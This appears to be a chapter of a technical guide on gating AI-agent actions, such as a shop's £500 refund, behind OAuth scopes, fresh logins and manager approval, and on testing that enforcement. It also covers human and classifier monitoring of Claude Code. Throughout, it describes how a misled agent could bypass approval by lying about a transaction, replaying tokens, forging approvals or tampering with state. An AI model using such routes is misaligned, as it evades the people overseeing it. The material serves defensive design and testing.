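Asking for every scope at the start would be worse, since the agent would hold them all day. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), agents tend to request everything they might need. Cloudflare, a network company, now lets developers mark some scopes as optional so that users can decline them.

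The Model Context Protocol is ambiguous about which scopes a client should request at step-up. Its description of the flow has the client add the missing scope to those it previously *requested*, but an earlier passage refers to those previously *granted*. If Daniel has declined a scope, a client that follows the first wording will ask him for it again at every step-up. Using the granted scopes avoids this. The draft of the protocol's next revision also contains both wordings.

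The flow also needs a user who can grant the scope. The customer support agent logs in with a service account, and the standard lets such clients either attempt step-up or stop immediately. Stopping makes more sense for the shop because Maya has no authority to widen the service account's permissions.

Some clients may not offer the step-up flow even when a user is present. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a February 2026 post on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, a user reports having to log out completely and repeat the consent process to add a scope. This is a single report about an old version, so Cursor may have fixed the problem since.

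### A fresh login

Even if the agent's token had carried `refunds:write` since nine o'clock, the scope wouldn't show whether Daniel was still at his desk at two. He might have gone home and left the agent working through a queue, or somebody else might be using his computer.

OAuth has a separate standard for this problem, RFC 9470. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, give the example of an online shop that wants a stronger login for purchases above a certain value. The authorisation server can't apply that rule when Daniel logs in, because it doesn't know what he will later ask for. The service therefore has to make the demand when the call arrives:

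```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer acr_values="shop-security-key",
  max_age="300",
  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  error_description="Please log in again with your security key"
```

`acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference. The service and the authorisation server agree on what the names mean, and the standard doesn't rank them. `max_age` is the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt.

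The client sends Daniel to the authorisation server with both values. He logs in with his security key, and the client gets a new token that records how he logged in (`acr`) and when (`auth_time`). If t is the time of the call, the service accepts the token only if the kind of login is on its list and:

t − auth_time ≤ max_age

The login from nine o'clock is 18,000 seconds old by two o'clock. The limit is 300 seconds, so the service refuses the request. Renewing the token doesn't help, because renewal leaves `auth_time` at nine o'clock. If renewal reset `auth_time`, an agent running overnight would always seem to have somebody watching it.

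A token can stay valid long after its login has become too old for a service to accept. One of Bertocci and Campbell's example tokens lasts 2,800 seconds, and the authorisation server issued it two seconds after the user logged in. A service that applied the five-second `max_age` from another of their examples would accept that token for only three seconds.

If the authorisation server can't provide the kind of login the service requires, it should return an error instead of another token. Otherwise the client could keep fetching tokens that the service keeps rejecting.

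Bertocci and Campbell also point out that a client may do better to keep both its old token and the new one, and choose between them for each call. This would help with wide scopes too, because the client could use the `orders:read` token for lookups and save the wider one for refunds. But the client would still hold the wider token, so a harness that chose the wrong token would undo the benefit.

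A fresh login doesn't show what Daniel meant to authorise. If he logs in at 14:01, every call his token permits will pass the check until 14:06, including calls he knows nothing about. He may also have logged in only because a window prompted him to. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse its ability to trigger such prompts.

#### Why the scope flow can't stand in for it

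The Model Context Protocol doesn't list RFC 9470 among the standards that its authorisation rules build on. In *MCP* (2026), the login-software company WorkOS notes that `insufficient_user_authentication`, `acr_values`, `max_age` and `auth_time` don't appear in those rules. A server that uses the protocol therefore has no standard way to ask for a more recent login.

WorkOS sells a product that fills this gap, but the company's warning about the similar names is sound. A developer who reads that the protocol supports step-up might return `insufficient_scope` when Daniel's login is old. The client would then request more permissions. If the authorisation server granted them without making Daniel log in again, the agent would gain permissions because nobody was supervising it.

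Agents make this gap larger than in an ordinary web application. People use agents so they can do something else while the agent works, and a task that pauses in the evening may resume the next morning under the previous day's login. Daniel's permission to make refunds may still be valid then, but his login is almost no evidence of who is there.

### Approval of one exact refund

The shop's rule requires Priya's approval for the £500. Neither a wider scope nor a fresh login provides that, because Daniel can supply both himself. The shop needs *transaction approval*, which is step-up approval bound to one exact operation and its arguments.

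Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a way to add this to OAuth. The refund service writes a description of the refund and signs it. The agent passes the signed description on but can't change it without breaking the signature. For the dishwasher, the contents could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://login.shop.example",
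  "iat": 1796479200,
  "exp": 1796479500,
  "jti": "challenge-20418",
  "txn": "refund-88213",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["issue"],
    "order_id": "7755",
    "amount_pence": 50000
  }],
  "reason": "Refunds above £100 need a manager's approval.",
  "act": { "sub": "back-office-agent" }
}
```

`iss` is the service that wrote the challenge, and `aud` is the authorisation server that should handle it. The next two lines give the issue and expiry times, which are five minutes apart. `jti` identifies the challenge and `txn` the transaction. The optional `act` field records who attempted the refund.

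The proposal separates the agent, which attempted the refund, from the client, which deals with the authorisation server. Here the client is the staff application that Daniel has open.

1. The agent requests the refund, with a header stating that it can relay a challenge.
2. The refund service refuses and returns the signed challenge.
3. The agent passes the challenge to the staff application, which checks the signature. It may show Daniel the contents and let him stop there.
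4. The application sends the challenge to the authorisation server. That server also checks it, works out from the shop's policy that Priya has to decide, and asks her.
5. The application asks the authorisation server for the result at intervals, by default every five seconds, since Priya may take a while to answer.
6. Priya approves, and the authorisation server issues a token that carries the same `txn` value and describes the approved refund. This description may be narrower than the one in the challenge but never broader.
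7. The agent repeats the refund with this token. The service checks where the token came from, whether it has expired, and whether its `txn` value and description match the refund that the agent is requesting.

The proposal doesn't trust the agent to describe the refund, so a misled agent gets little from lying:

| What the agent does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Calls it "a routine £5 refund" in a message | The authorisation server may not base the decision on the agent's wording |
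| Changes the amount in the challenge to £5 | The signature no longer matches, so the authorisation server rejects the challenge |
| Uses Priya's approval to refund £600, or a different order | The refund service compares the token's description with the request |
| Uses the approval twice | The refund service refuses the second call, if it accepts each token only once |

The last protection is only a recommendation. According to Rosomakho and colleagues, a service should accept a token only once if the operation is high-impact or if repeating it would have a further effect. A refund qualifies, so the shop should require single-use tokens and keep a record of those already used.

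The comparison in the third row works only for details that the description includes. If the service left out `order_id`, Priya would approve a £500 refund without specifying the order, and the agent could use her approval for any order. The developer has to include every argument that matters to the decision.

A service may send a challenge only if the agent has signalled that it can relay one, or if the service knows this some other way. For any other agent, the refund service should fail closed and refuse the refund. Letting the £500 through because the agent can't handle a challenge would give attackers a reason to leave out the header.

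#### What the signature doesn't prove

A signature shows that the description came from the refund service, but it doesn't make the refund correct. If the agent picks the wrong order, as in the mix-up between Maya's kettle and toaster, the service signs an accurate description of the wrong refund. Only Priya could catch that, by checking what Maya had sent back.

The token also doesn't prove that a person made the decision. Rosomakho and colleagues allow the authorisation server to approve an operation by policy, without asking anybody. This could suit the shop for small refunds, but the shop has to configure the server so that a refund of £500 always goes to a manager.

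#### The status of the proposal

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes standards such as OAuth. Version 00 is dated 25 June 2026 and expires on 27 December 2026. No newer version seems to have appeared, and there is no sign that the IETF's OAuth group has adopted the draft. The IETF (2026) lists slides about it among the materials for the group's session on 23 July, but a draft can be presented without being adopted.

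In a copy of Rosomakho (2026) from 3 May, the authorisation server issues a special transaction token. The June version instead uses an ordinary OAuth access token so that services can keep their existing code for checking tokens.

The group also has many individual drafts to consider, more than 70 by one count in DeCock (2026), *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, a review of the summer's work on identity standards. DeCock calls this draft early but is following it particularly closely. Developers can learn from its design now, but its field names and error codes may change before any service supports them.

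### What each check misses alone

Suppose that the refund service used only one of the three checks:

| Only check in use | A £500 refund that would still go through |
|---|---|
| Wider scope | Daniel has already granted `refunds:write`. He leaves his computer unlocked, and a colleague asks the agent for a refund |
| Fresh login | Daniel logs in again for the dishwasher. Two minutes later, planted text leads the agent to refund £500 on another order as well |
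| Transaction approval | Priya leaves her computer unlocked, and Daniel uses it to approve his own request |

The last row is possible because Rosomakho and colleagues leave the method of identifying the approver to the authorisation server. A login check on Daniel wouldn't help, since he is present. The authorisation server has to require a fresh login from Priya when she approves.

With all three in place, the refund service could combine the first two demands, because RFC 9470 lets a service list missing scopes and login requirements in the same refusal. Daniel would log in with his security key and grant `refunds:write` in one visit. The agent would then try again and receive the challenge for Priya.

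After the refund, Priya's approval is used up, but the agent still has `refunds:write`. Another £500 refund would need a new approval from her, but a £90 refund would not because it is under the threshold, so the wider scope is still useful to an attacker.

The shop could avoid the leftover permission by never granting `refunds:write` to this agent. The agent's everyday token would only let it read orders, and each refund would need its own approval token. The authorisation server could approve small refunds by policy, so Priya wouldn't have to approve each one. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to request a small refund that the policy allows, so the policy would need to include the shop's limits on order totals and owners.

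### A confirmation dialog in the harness

Many harnesses have a simpler kind of approval. Before a risky call, the harness shows a window with the tool's name and arguments, and the user clicks "Allow" or "Deny". If Daniel clicks "Allow", the harness sends the refund request with the token it already had.

The refund service can't verify that this happened. It receives the same request and token whether Daniel read the window carefully, he had switched the windows off that morning, or a script with no window sent the request. An `approved: true` argument wouldn't help, since the model could have added it without his approval. DeCock notes that "human approval" in current agent systems often means a local question like this.

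A dialog may also describe the refund wrongly. If it shows the model's summary and the model has misread the request, the description Daniel is asked to approve will contain the same mistake. Raw arguments are safer but harder to understand. For example, `amount: 50000` means £500 if the service counts in pence, but a reader who assumes pounds will take it to mean £50,000. In a transaction challenge, the service that will pay the refund also writes the description, so it can state the amount in the units it will use.

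A dialog can still stop a mistake before the request leaves Daniel's computer, and for an action such as deleting a local file there may be no outside service to ask for approval. But the shop can't rely on the dialog to enforce the rule about Priya, because it appears to Daniel, who isn't allowed to decide, and a caller that bypasses the harness doesn't trigger it.

### What a shop can build before the standards arrive

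The shop doesn't have to wait for the IETF, because it controls the refund service. WorkOS recommends an approval page on the company's own website, with each approval tied to the user, the exact operation and a fresh login. For the dishwasher, it could work like this:

1. The refund service stores the requested refund with a status of "waiting" and returns its reference number to the agent.
2. The service sends Priya a link to the approval page. She logs in with her security key, and the page displays the order and amount that the service stored.
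3. Priya approves. The service records her name, the time of her login and a hash of the arguments, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order number or the amount.
4. The agent repeats the call with the reference number. The service recalculates the hash, checks that it matches, pays the refund and marks the approval as used.

The page has to check who opens the link. WorkOS describes an attack in which Alice starts a process like this and tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob completes the steps, believing they are his own, and Alice gets the benefit. The Model Context Protocol can deliver such links through URL mode elicitation, which sends the user to a web page that the client can't inspect. The protocol requires the server to verify the identity of whoever opens the page.

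The shop's page should check that the visitor is a manager and isn't Daniel. The usual safeguard, which checks that the person who opens the link also started the request, would be wrong here because Daniel started the request and Priya has to approve it.

This gives the shop most of what the draft offers, but only for its own refunds. A bank or a hosting company would have to build its own approval page, and each agent would need code for every service's version. A common format would remove that work if services and agents both adopted it.

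## Testing that approval is enforced

The shop now has software that is supposed to block any refund above £100 until a manager approves it. A tester has to try to get such a refund without approval. More generally, the tester is checking that a protected operation takes effect only if a valid, unexpired approval from an entitled party covers it.

At the shop, the protected operations are refunds above £100. Every such refund r in the ledger needs an approval a(r) that meets four conditions:

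- a(r) covers the order and the amount of r.
- The person who gave a(r) is a manager and didn't request the refund.
- The payment came after the approval and before its expiry: approved(a(r)) ≤ paid(r) < expires(a(r)).
- No two refunds share an approval: if r ≠ s, then a(r) ≠ a(s).

A script can check these conditions against the test ledger after every run, including runs that test something else. It may catch a refund that went through by a route nobody thought to test.

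### The states of an approval

An approval for Daniel's £500 refund on the dishwasher can be in six states:

| State | What has happened | If the agent now requests the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The refund service has refused the call and issued a challenge | Refuse |
| Pending | The authorisation server has accepted the challenge, but Priya hasn't answered | Refuse |
| Approved | Priya has agreed | Pay once |
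| Denied | Priya has declined | Refuse |
| Expired | A time limit has passed | Refuse |
| Used | The service has paid the refund | Refuse |

A request normally moves from requested to pending to approved to used. Priya can also deny a pending request, and a requested, pending or approved one can expire. Money should move only in the step from approved to used, so a tester can attempt the refund in each of the six states and expect a payment from the approved state and a refusal from the other five.

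OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* tells developers to control which transitions are possible, because an attacker may skip a step or take the steps out of order. For this refund, the tester should attempt at least these:

| Must be impossible | How to attempt it |
|---|---|
| Requested → used | Ignore the challenge and repeat the call with the agent's everyday token |
| Requested → approved | Submit the challenge and see whether the authorisation server approves £500 by policy, without asking anyone |
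| Pending → used | Repeat the call while Priya is still reading |
| Denied → approved | After Priya declines, submit the same challenge again |
| Expired → approved | Have Priya click "Approve" after the deadline |
| Used → used | Repeat a refund that the service has already paid |

Software can easily mistake a pending request for an approved one. In the draft by Rosomakho and colleagues, when the authorisation server accepts a challenge for processing, it returns an identifier and HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, although nobody has approved anything yet. If the application checks again while Priya is deciding, the server returns status 400 and the error `authorization_pending`. A harness that treats any 200 as approval will repeat the refund request too early, and the refund service should refuse it because the new token is missing.

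The mistake is more serious in the refund service. When the shop uses its own approval page, the agent receives a reference number as soon as the service stores the request. If the service checks only that the number exists, it would pay the £500 before Priya had opened the page.

### Changing one thing at a time

Rosomakho and colleagues list seven checks the refund service must make before it accepts an approval token. A tester can write a negative test for each check by starting with a valid approval and changing one thing.

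As in any paired test, the approval must be the only possible reason for a refusal. In the test copy, order 7755 costs £1,200 so that a second refund of £500 stays within the order total. Another customer's order, 7761, costs the same and is just as eligible for a refund.

The tester also needs correctly signed tokens that each contain one wrong value. Editing a real token breaks its signature, so the service will refuse it whether or not it checks the changed value. A test authorisation server, whose key the test refund service trusts, can sign a token with any contents.

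| Change | Expected refusal | State to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | None: the service pays £500 | One new ledger entry, and the approval in the "used" state |
| Amount: request 50,001 pence | The approval covers 50,000 | The ledger for order 7755 |
| Recipient: request order 7761, so that another customer gets the money | The approval covers order 7755 | The ledger for both orders |
| Transaction: the token carries `refund-88214` | The challenge was for `refund-88213` | Both transaction records |
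| Audience: the token names the warehouse service | The token is for a different service | The refund ledger |
| Issuer: another authorisation server signed the token | The challenge named a different server | The refund ledger |
| Agent: the token names the customer support agent | The back-office agent requested the refund | The ledger, and the agent recorded in the log |
| Expiry: send the token after its time limit | The token is too old | The ledger, and the approval in the "expired" state |
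| Second use: repeat the unchanged call | The approval is used up | Still only one ledger entry |

The second-use test comes right after the unchanged call. Every other row needs a fresh approval, because a refused attempt may have changed the old one. OWASP suggests cancelling an approval when someone modifies the transaction, and a service that does this will refuse every later call made with that approval.

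The draft doesn't specify whether an approval for £500 also authorises a refund of £450. A service that compares hashes of the arguments will refuse the £450 refund, while one that treats £500 as a maximum will pay it. The shop has to choose between these behaviours before the tester can write a test for this case.

A request can also contain an argument that the approval didn't cover. Suppose a developer gives `issue_refund` an optional `refund_to` argument, which sends the money to a different card. A call that uses it could still match the order and amount that Priya approved. OWASP describes attackers who add parameters to a request in this way, so the tester should add `refund_to` to an approved call and expect a refusal.

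The agent test in the table shows only that the service reads the agent's name in the token. It would not catch a support agent that steals a genuine token issued to the back-office agent, because the name would be correct. To prevent this, the token has to be *sender-constrained*, meaning that it works only for a caller that holds a particular cryptographic key. Rosomakho and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens for high-impact operations. The tester can check the constraint by presenting the genuine token from an agent that holds a different key.

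Three time limits apply, and each needs its own test. With the values in the draft's examples, the staff application has 300 seconds to submit the challenge, Priya then has 300 seconds to answer, and the token lasts 120 seconds. The refund could go through up to 12 minutes after the service wrote the challenge. The tester can set shorter limits on the test system to avoid long waits, but should still wait slightly past each limit, because many services allow for small differences between clocks.

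#### Tests of the authorisation server

The draft doesn't require the token to name the person who approved the refund, so the refund service may be unable to check whether Priya or Daniel approved it. The authorisation server has to check this instead. The tester logs in as Daniel and tries to approve Daniel's own request, which must fail, then logs in as Priya and approves the same request, which must succeed.

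The authorisation server must also reject a challenge that has been altered, has expired, is addressed to another server, or comes from a service it doesn't recognise or an application that isn't allowed to make the request. These tests work like those in the table, with a valid challenge as the starting point.

The draft's minimum checks for the authorisation server don't include whether it has already handled a challenge. If Priya declines and Daniel's application resubmits the challenge before its five minutes are up, the server might ask a different manager. If the application submits it twice and Priya approves both requests, the server might issue two tokens for one transaction. The tokens would differ, so a refund service that only records used tokens would pay twice. It has to record the transaction identifier as well. The test is to obtain and use both tokens, then check that the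 ledger has only one entry.

### Approvals that no manager gave

Besides the invented `approved: true` argument, the tester should try approvals that look more convincing, such as a chat message in which Daniel claims that Priya has agreed, or a forged email from her in the material the agent reads. If the agent can control a browser in which Daniel is logged in, the tester can give it the link meant for Priya. In each case, the approval record should not change and no money should move.

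Client software can also answer a confirmation question without asking anyone. Since the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs a confirmation partway through a call returns a result marked `input_required` along with the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the protocol's Python library, includes an example client that accepts every question with a fixed answer and shows nothing to a user. The guide notes that a real application would put its user interface where the example supplies the fixed answer.

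That example makes a good test client. The tester connects it to the refund service and requests a £500 refund. If the service pays, it has accepted an answer from Daniel's client as Priya's approval.

#### State that passes through the client

Under the July revision, a server can put the information it needs into a string called `requestState`, which the client returns when it repeats the call. The server then doesn't have to store the call while it waits for the answer.

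*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a hypothetical server that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files. The `requestState` string records that the process is at step 1 and lists the files. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and replaces the listed files with the system's password file. The server then deletes the password file without asking for confirmation.

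The *Multi Round-Trip Requests* part of the Model Context Protocol standard requires servers to protect the string against changes whenever it affects authorisation. It also recommends tying the string to a user, a short time limit and the original request. The Python library's standard server does this by default, with a limit of 600 seconds for each round. Its low-level server sends the string unprotected unless the developer adds protection.

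The tester can again change one thing at a time: alter a character in the requestState string, wait until it expires, return it under another user's login, or attach it to a call with a different order number. The library returns the same message in every case, "Invalid or expired requestState", and logs the real reason on the server. The tester therefore has to read the log to confirm that the intended check caused the refusal.

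Two of the library's protections have gaps that a test should cover:

- **The user:** if a proxy in front of the server handles logins, the library has no user to tie the string to unless the developer supplies one. The test with another user's login has to run in the same arrangement that the shop will use for real customers.
- **Repeated use:** tying the string to a user, a time and a request doesn't make it single-use. The standard leaves that to the server. The tester should send the confirmed call twice within the time limit and check that the second one has no effect.

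Some clients can't show questions. In that case, Körbächer recommends refusing a destructive operation cleanly instead of hanging or falling back to something unsafe. A tester can check this by connecting a client that doesn't declare support for questions and verifying that the service refuses the refund instead of issuing it without confirmation.

### When the approval service fails

OWASP warns that an attacker should never be able to change the outcome of an authorisation by causing an error. The shop's refund service should fail closed, so the tester causes faults on purpose while the £500 refund is waiting for approval:

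| Fault | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| Stop the authorisation server | The code treats no answer as no objection |
| Let it accept the connection but never reply | The code pays when its timer runs out |
| Make it return an error | The error handler carries on to the payment |
| Make it return an empty reply with status 200 | The code looks for a refusal, doesn't find one, and pays |
| Disconnect the record of used approvals | The service can't tell whether an approval is new, and assumes that it is |

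The ledger should stay the same in every case. The tester then runs a matching case that should be permitted, repairing the fault, having Priya approve the refund and checking that it goes through.

An outage shouldn't always stop a refund. If Priya approved the refund a minute before the outage, the refund service may be able to verify the token with keys it already holds, in which case it should pay. The tester should decide which case a test covers before switching anything off.

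A fault after the payment can instead lead someone to approve a second refund. Suppose the service pays £500 but the connection drops before the agent gets the reply. The agent repeats the call, and the service correctly refuses it because the approval is used up. If the refusal doesn't show that the first call succeeded, Daniel may conclude that the refund failed and ask Priya for a new approval. She grants it, and Maya receives £1,000. Each refund has its own valid approval, so the four conditions hold. The tester should cut the connection after the payment but before the reply arrives, and check that the repeated call reports the existing refund.

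### Changes between approval and payment

An approval can be genuine and still be out of date when the service uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. OWASP gives the example of malware that resubmits the first step in the background and overwrites the transaction before the user confirms it. On the shop's own approval page, the test would be:

1. The agent requests £500 on order 7755, and Priya opens the page.
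2. The tester submits order 7761 under the same reference number.
3. Priya's page still shows the dishwasher, and she clicks "Approve".
4. The agent repeats the call for order 7761.

The service must not pay. A hash of the arguments helps only if it is calculated from the arguments Priya saw. If the service calculates it from the stored record when she clicks, the hash will include the new order number and match the agent's call. The simplest fix is to refuse any change to a stored request and make the agent submit a new one.

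The facts around the refund can also change after Priya approves it, even if the order number and the amount stay the same. For example, somebody might make another refund on the dishwasher. The order costs £1,200, so if £700 has already been refunded, the approved £500 brings the total to exactly £1,200 and the service should pay. If £701 has already been refunded, it should refuse. The tester can add either amount to the test ledger between the approval and the payment. OWASP recommends a final check tied to the execution itself, and the shop's check has to include the order total as well as the approval.

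The shop also needs to decide whether Priya's approval still counts if she stops being a manager in those few minutes. Either choice is defensible, but the test's expected result depends on it.

Two identical calls can arrive at the same time with the same approval. As with the daily limit, the service has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. The tester repeatedly sends both calls at once and checks that each approval results in exactly one payment.

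### Saved choices and unguarded routes

Suppose the harness prompts Daniel to confirm a £90 refund on the kettle's order and he selects "Always allow". If the harness saves only the tool's name, he has confirmed every future refund. OWASP warns about a similar design in which the user authorises once and the application then accepts any transaction for the rest of the session.

The tester should read the exact wording of the button, since that is what Daniel agreed to, and then vary the next call. If the button allows refunds on this order, another refund on it should go through without a prompt. A refund on a different order should trigger a new prompt, as should a call to another tool or a call made after a different member of staff has logged in. A £500 refund should still need Priya's approval whatever the harness has saved, because the refund service doesn't use the harness's settings.

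Other ways to make a refund may have no approval check. The tester should list every program and credential that can make one, and attempt a £500 refund through each without an approval. The list should include the shop's staff script, the payment company's own key and any job that processes refunds in bulk. OWASP adds that when developers build a new approval method on top of old code, they often leave the old request format working, so an attacker can keep using it.

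The July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to put the tool's name in an HTTP header as well as in the request body, so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without reading the body. A tester can also send a request with `get_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. If the gateway relies on the header and the server runs the tool named in the body, the refund gets past the gateway's rules.

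### Where to run the tests and who plays Priya

| Where | What to test there |
|---|---|
| Refund service | Altered, expired and reused approvals, faults, simultaneous calls, and changes to the order |
| Authorisation server | Who may approve, altered challenges, and late or repeated answers |
| Harness | Pending requests, saved choices, and whether the dialog shows the real arguments |
| Whole system | One complete refund, a denied one, and every alternative route to the money |

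Most of these tests check enforcement at the refund service, and a script can run them in seconds. The tester can reserve the slower runs of the whole system for the last row.

A person can't click "Approve" for every run, so the tester has to automate the approver's response. The OpenID Foundation's *Submission of Certification Results for OpenID Connect RPs* shows how an existing test suite does this. The foundation publishes standards for online identity, and the suite covers FAPI-CIBA, a standard that lets a bank ask its customer for approval on a separate device, such as a phone. Depending on the test, a person has to approve, deny or ignore the request. For automated runs, the developer can supply a web address that the suite calls with "allow" or "deny" when a test needs a response.

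The suite also requires two registered clients so that it can try one client's valid token with the other's certificate. The shop can use the same setup to test whether it rejects stolen approval tokens.

One FAPI-CIBA test can't always be automated. It sends an awkward message for the approval screen, and if the server accepts the message, the developer has to submit a screenshot showing that it displayed correctly. The shop needs a similar check by eye, because a script that presses "Approve" for Priya won't detect whether her page shows £50,000 instead of £500.

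An address that approves refunds automatically would be a serious weakness on the live system. The shop should include it only in test builds, and another negative test should confirm that the live system doesn't respond to requests sent to it.

### Removing a check on purpose

If all these tests pass, the service may be sound, or the tests may be too weak to find anything. To find out, the tester can delete one check from a copy of the refund service and run the suite again. At least one test should now fail. Programmers call the general technique *mutation testing*.

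| Deleted check | Test that should fail | Mistake in the test that would hide the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Approval not yet used | Second use | The dishwasher costs £600, so the order total blocks the repeat |
| Audience | Wrong audience | The tester edited the token by hand, so the signature check blocks it |
| Transaction identifier | Wrong transaction | The token also describes a different amount |
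| Expiry | Expired token | The tester had already used that token, so the single-use check blocks it |

In all four cases, the flawed test passes on the complete service, as a good test would. It also passes after the tester deletes the check, which reveals the flaw. Deleting each of the refund service's seven checks in turn takes only seven more runs. The tester can evaluate the fault tests in the same way, by changing an error handler so that it allows the payment.

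Sometimes deleting a check makes no test fail, because another check does the same job. If the service compares both a hash and the individual arguments, deleting only one of these comparisons won't change the test results. The tester should then delete both, and the test with the wrong amount should fail.

The Model Context Protocol project tests its conformance suite in a similar way. The suite comes with a valid example client and a deliberately broken one that leaves out required fields and is supposed to fail.

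### Published conformance tests

The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* tests whether clients and servers follow the protocol. One scenario, `auth/scope-step-up`, covers the step-up flow. The test server refuses a tool call with `insufficient_scope`, and the client has to obtain a token with wider scope and try again.

The protocol's Ruby library failed this scenario until June 2026. In *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)*, koic (2026) explains that the library started the login process only after a 401 refusal, so a 403 made the call fail for good. The library's test client also could never have triggered the step-up, because it only listed the tools, and the scenario requires the wider scope only when the client calls one. After koic fixed both problems, the library passed all 22 checks.

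koic also wrote tests for what the client shouldn't do. It shouldn't start a login after a 403 that doesn't mention scopes, retry more than once if the server keeps refusing, or use a refresh token, which would only bring back the permissions that the server had just rejected.

Testers should check that a client keeps its earlier scopes when it requests a new one. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* (Soormally) describes a trial with an example client from the protocol's TypeScript library. The client had permission to read employee records and then requested permission to change them. It replaced the old scope with the new one and lost the ability to read. When it asked for read access again, it lost the ability to write, and it went on opening the browser in an endless loop. The July revision tells clients to combine the scopes. The test server should require the client to read, then write,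 then read again. koic's client passed by requesting the scope named in the refusal, so the 22 checks may not test whether a client keeps its earlier scopes.

All of this tests whether a client can obtain more permission, not whether a service withholds a refund until a manager approves it. An agent whose token already has the scope never has to request more permission, so client and server could both pass the scenario and still pay a £500 refund without Priya's approval.

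Some tests of the server's side already exist. The web framework Plain publishes a list of conformance scenarios it is expected to fail, including twelve for the new confirmation questions, which Plain hasn't implemented. One of the twelve tampers with the returned state. None has a name that mentions expiry, another user or a second use, so the shop would have to write those tests. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage* reports a pass on a suite for server authorisation, but that suite belongs to a separate copy of the framework and follows the November 2025 revision.

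A project that keeps a list of expected failures can report a successful build while a security scenario fails. The Ruby library's step-up scenario was on such a list before koic's change. A published grade can also hide a failure. Under a Model Context Protocol proposal on conformance testing, top-tier libraries must pass every test, but second-tier libraries need to pass only 80%. The shop should check the results of the individual scenarios it depends on.

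The tests can also be wrong. In *error in FAPI-CIBA certification tests*, the person who wrote the suite's expiry test reports misreading the standard. The test told the user not to respond and then waited for a notification that the request had expired. The standard requires a notification after a successful or failed login, and the test's writer had counted an ignored request as a failed login. A server could have followed the standard and still failed the test.

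There seems to be no published test suite yet for approval of one exact operation. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) describes tests of whether different companies' clients, gateways and servers work together. The standards it lists cover logging in, identifying clients and central control by an employer, but not a fresh login or the transaction challenge. The FAPI-CIBA suite is the closest model for the shop because it tests what happens when a person refuses and when a person never answers.

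## How often approvers stop a dangerous call

If Priya approved every refund request without reading it, the refund service would still pass every test of its approval rule, because no refund goes out before she approves it. Those tests check only that the service enforces the rule, so the shop has to measure separately whether she would turn down a bad request.

An approver's overall approval rate is a poor measure of how often they stop dangerous calls. If 10 of 1,000 calls are dangerous, a perfect approver has an approval rate of 99%, and someone who approves every call without reading it has a rate of 100%. A better measure is how many of the ten the approver stops, but in ordinary use nobody knows which ten are dangerous. Researchers therefore plant dangerous calls and count the refusals.

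### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called the classifier reviews risky calls in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, and it is now the default on all plans, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the main study behind the decision.

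A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous, and the vendor recorded the answer. Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

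| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the totals for blocked commands and for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers are calculated from these by subtraction. If either reviewer could have stopped a command, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

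Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is called *approval fatigue*. People who have to answer many requests stop paying close attention to them. But fatigue explains only part of the low blocking rate, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

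In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some requests more closely, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer another design. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

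The study is limited because the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let it run unattended. Its article doesn't give the rate at which harmless commands were blocked in the same sessions. The gap is so wide that auto mode is probably still better than habitual clicking at stopping clearly dangerous commands. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share Priya would stop, because she knows the business and has to answer for the money.

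Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What auto mode misses

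In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version of auto mode. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model evaluates the call again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
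| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage prevents about 800 wrongful blocks in every 10,000 calls, but it also lets through more of the dangerous calls.

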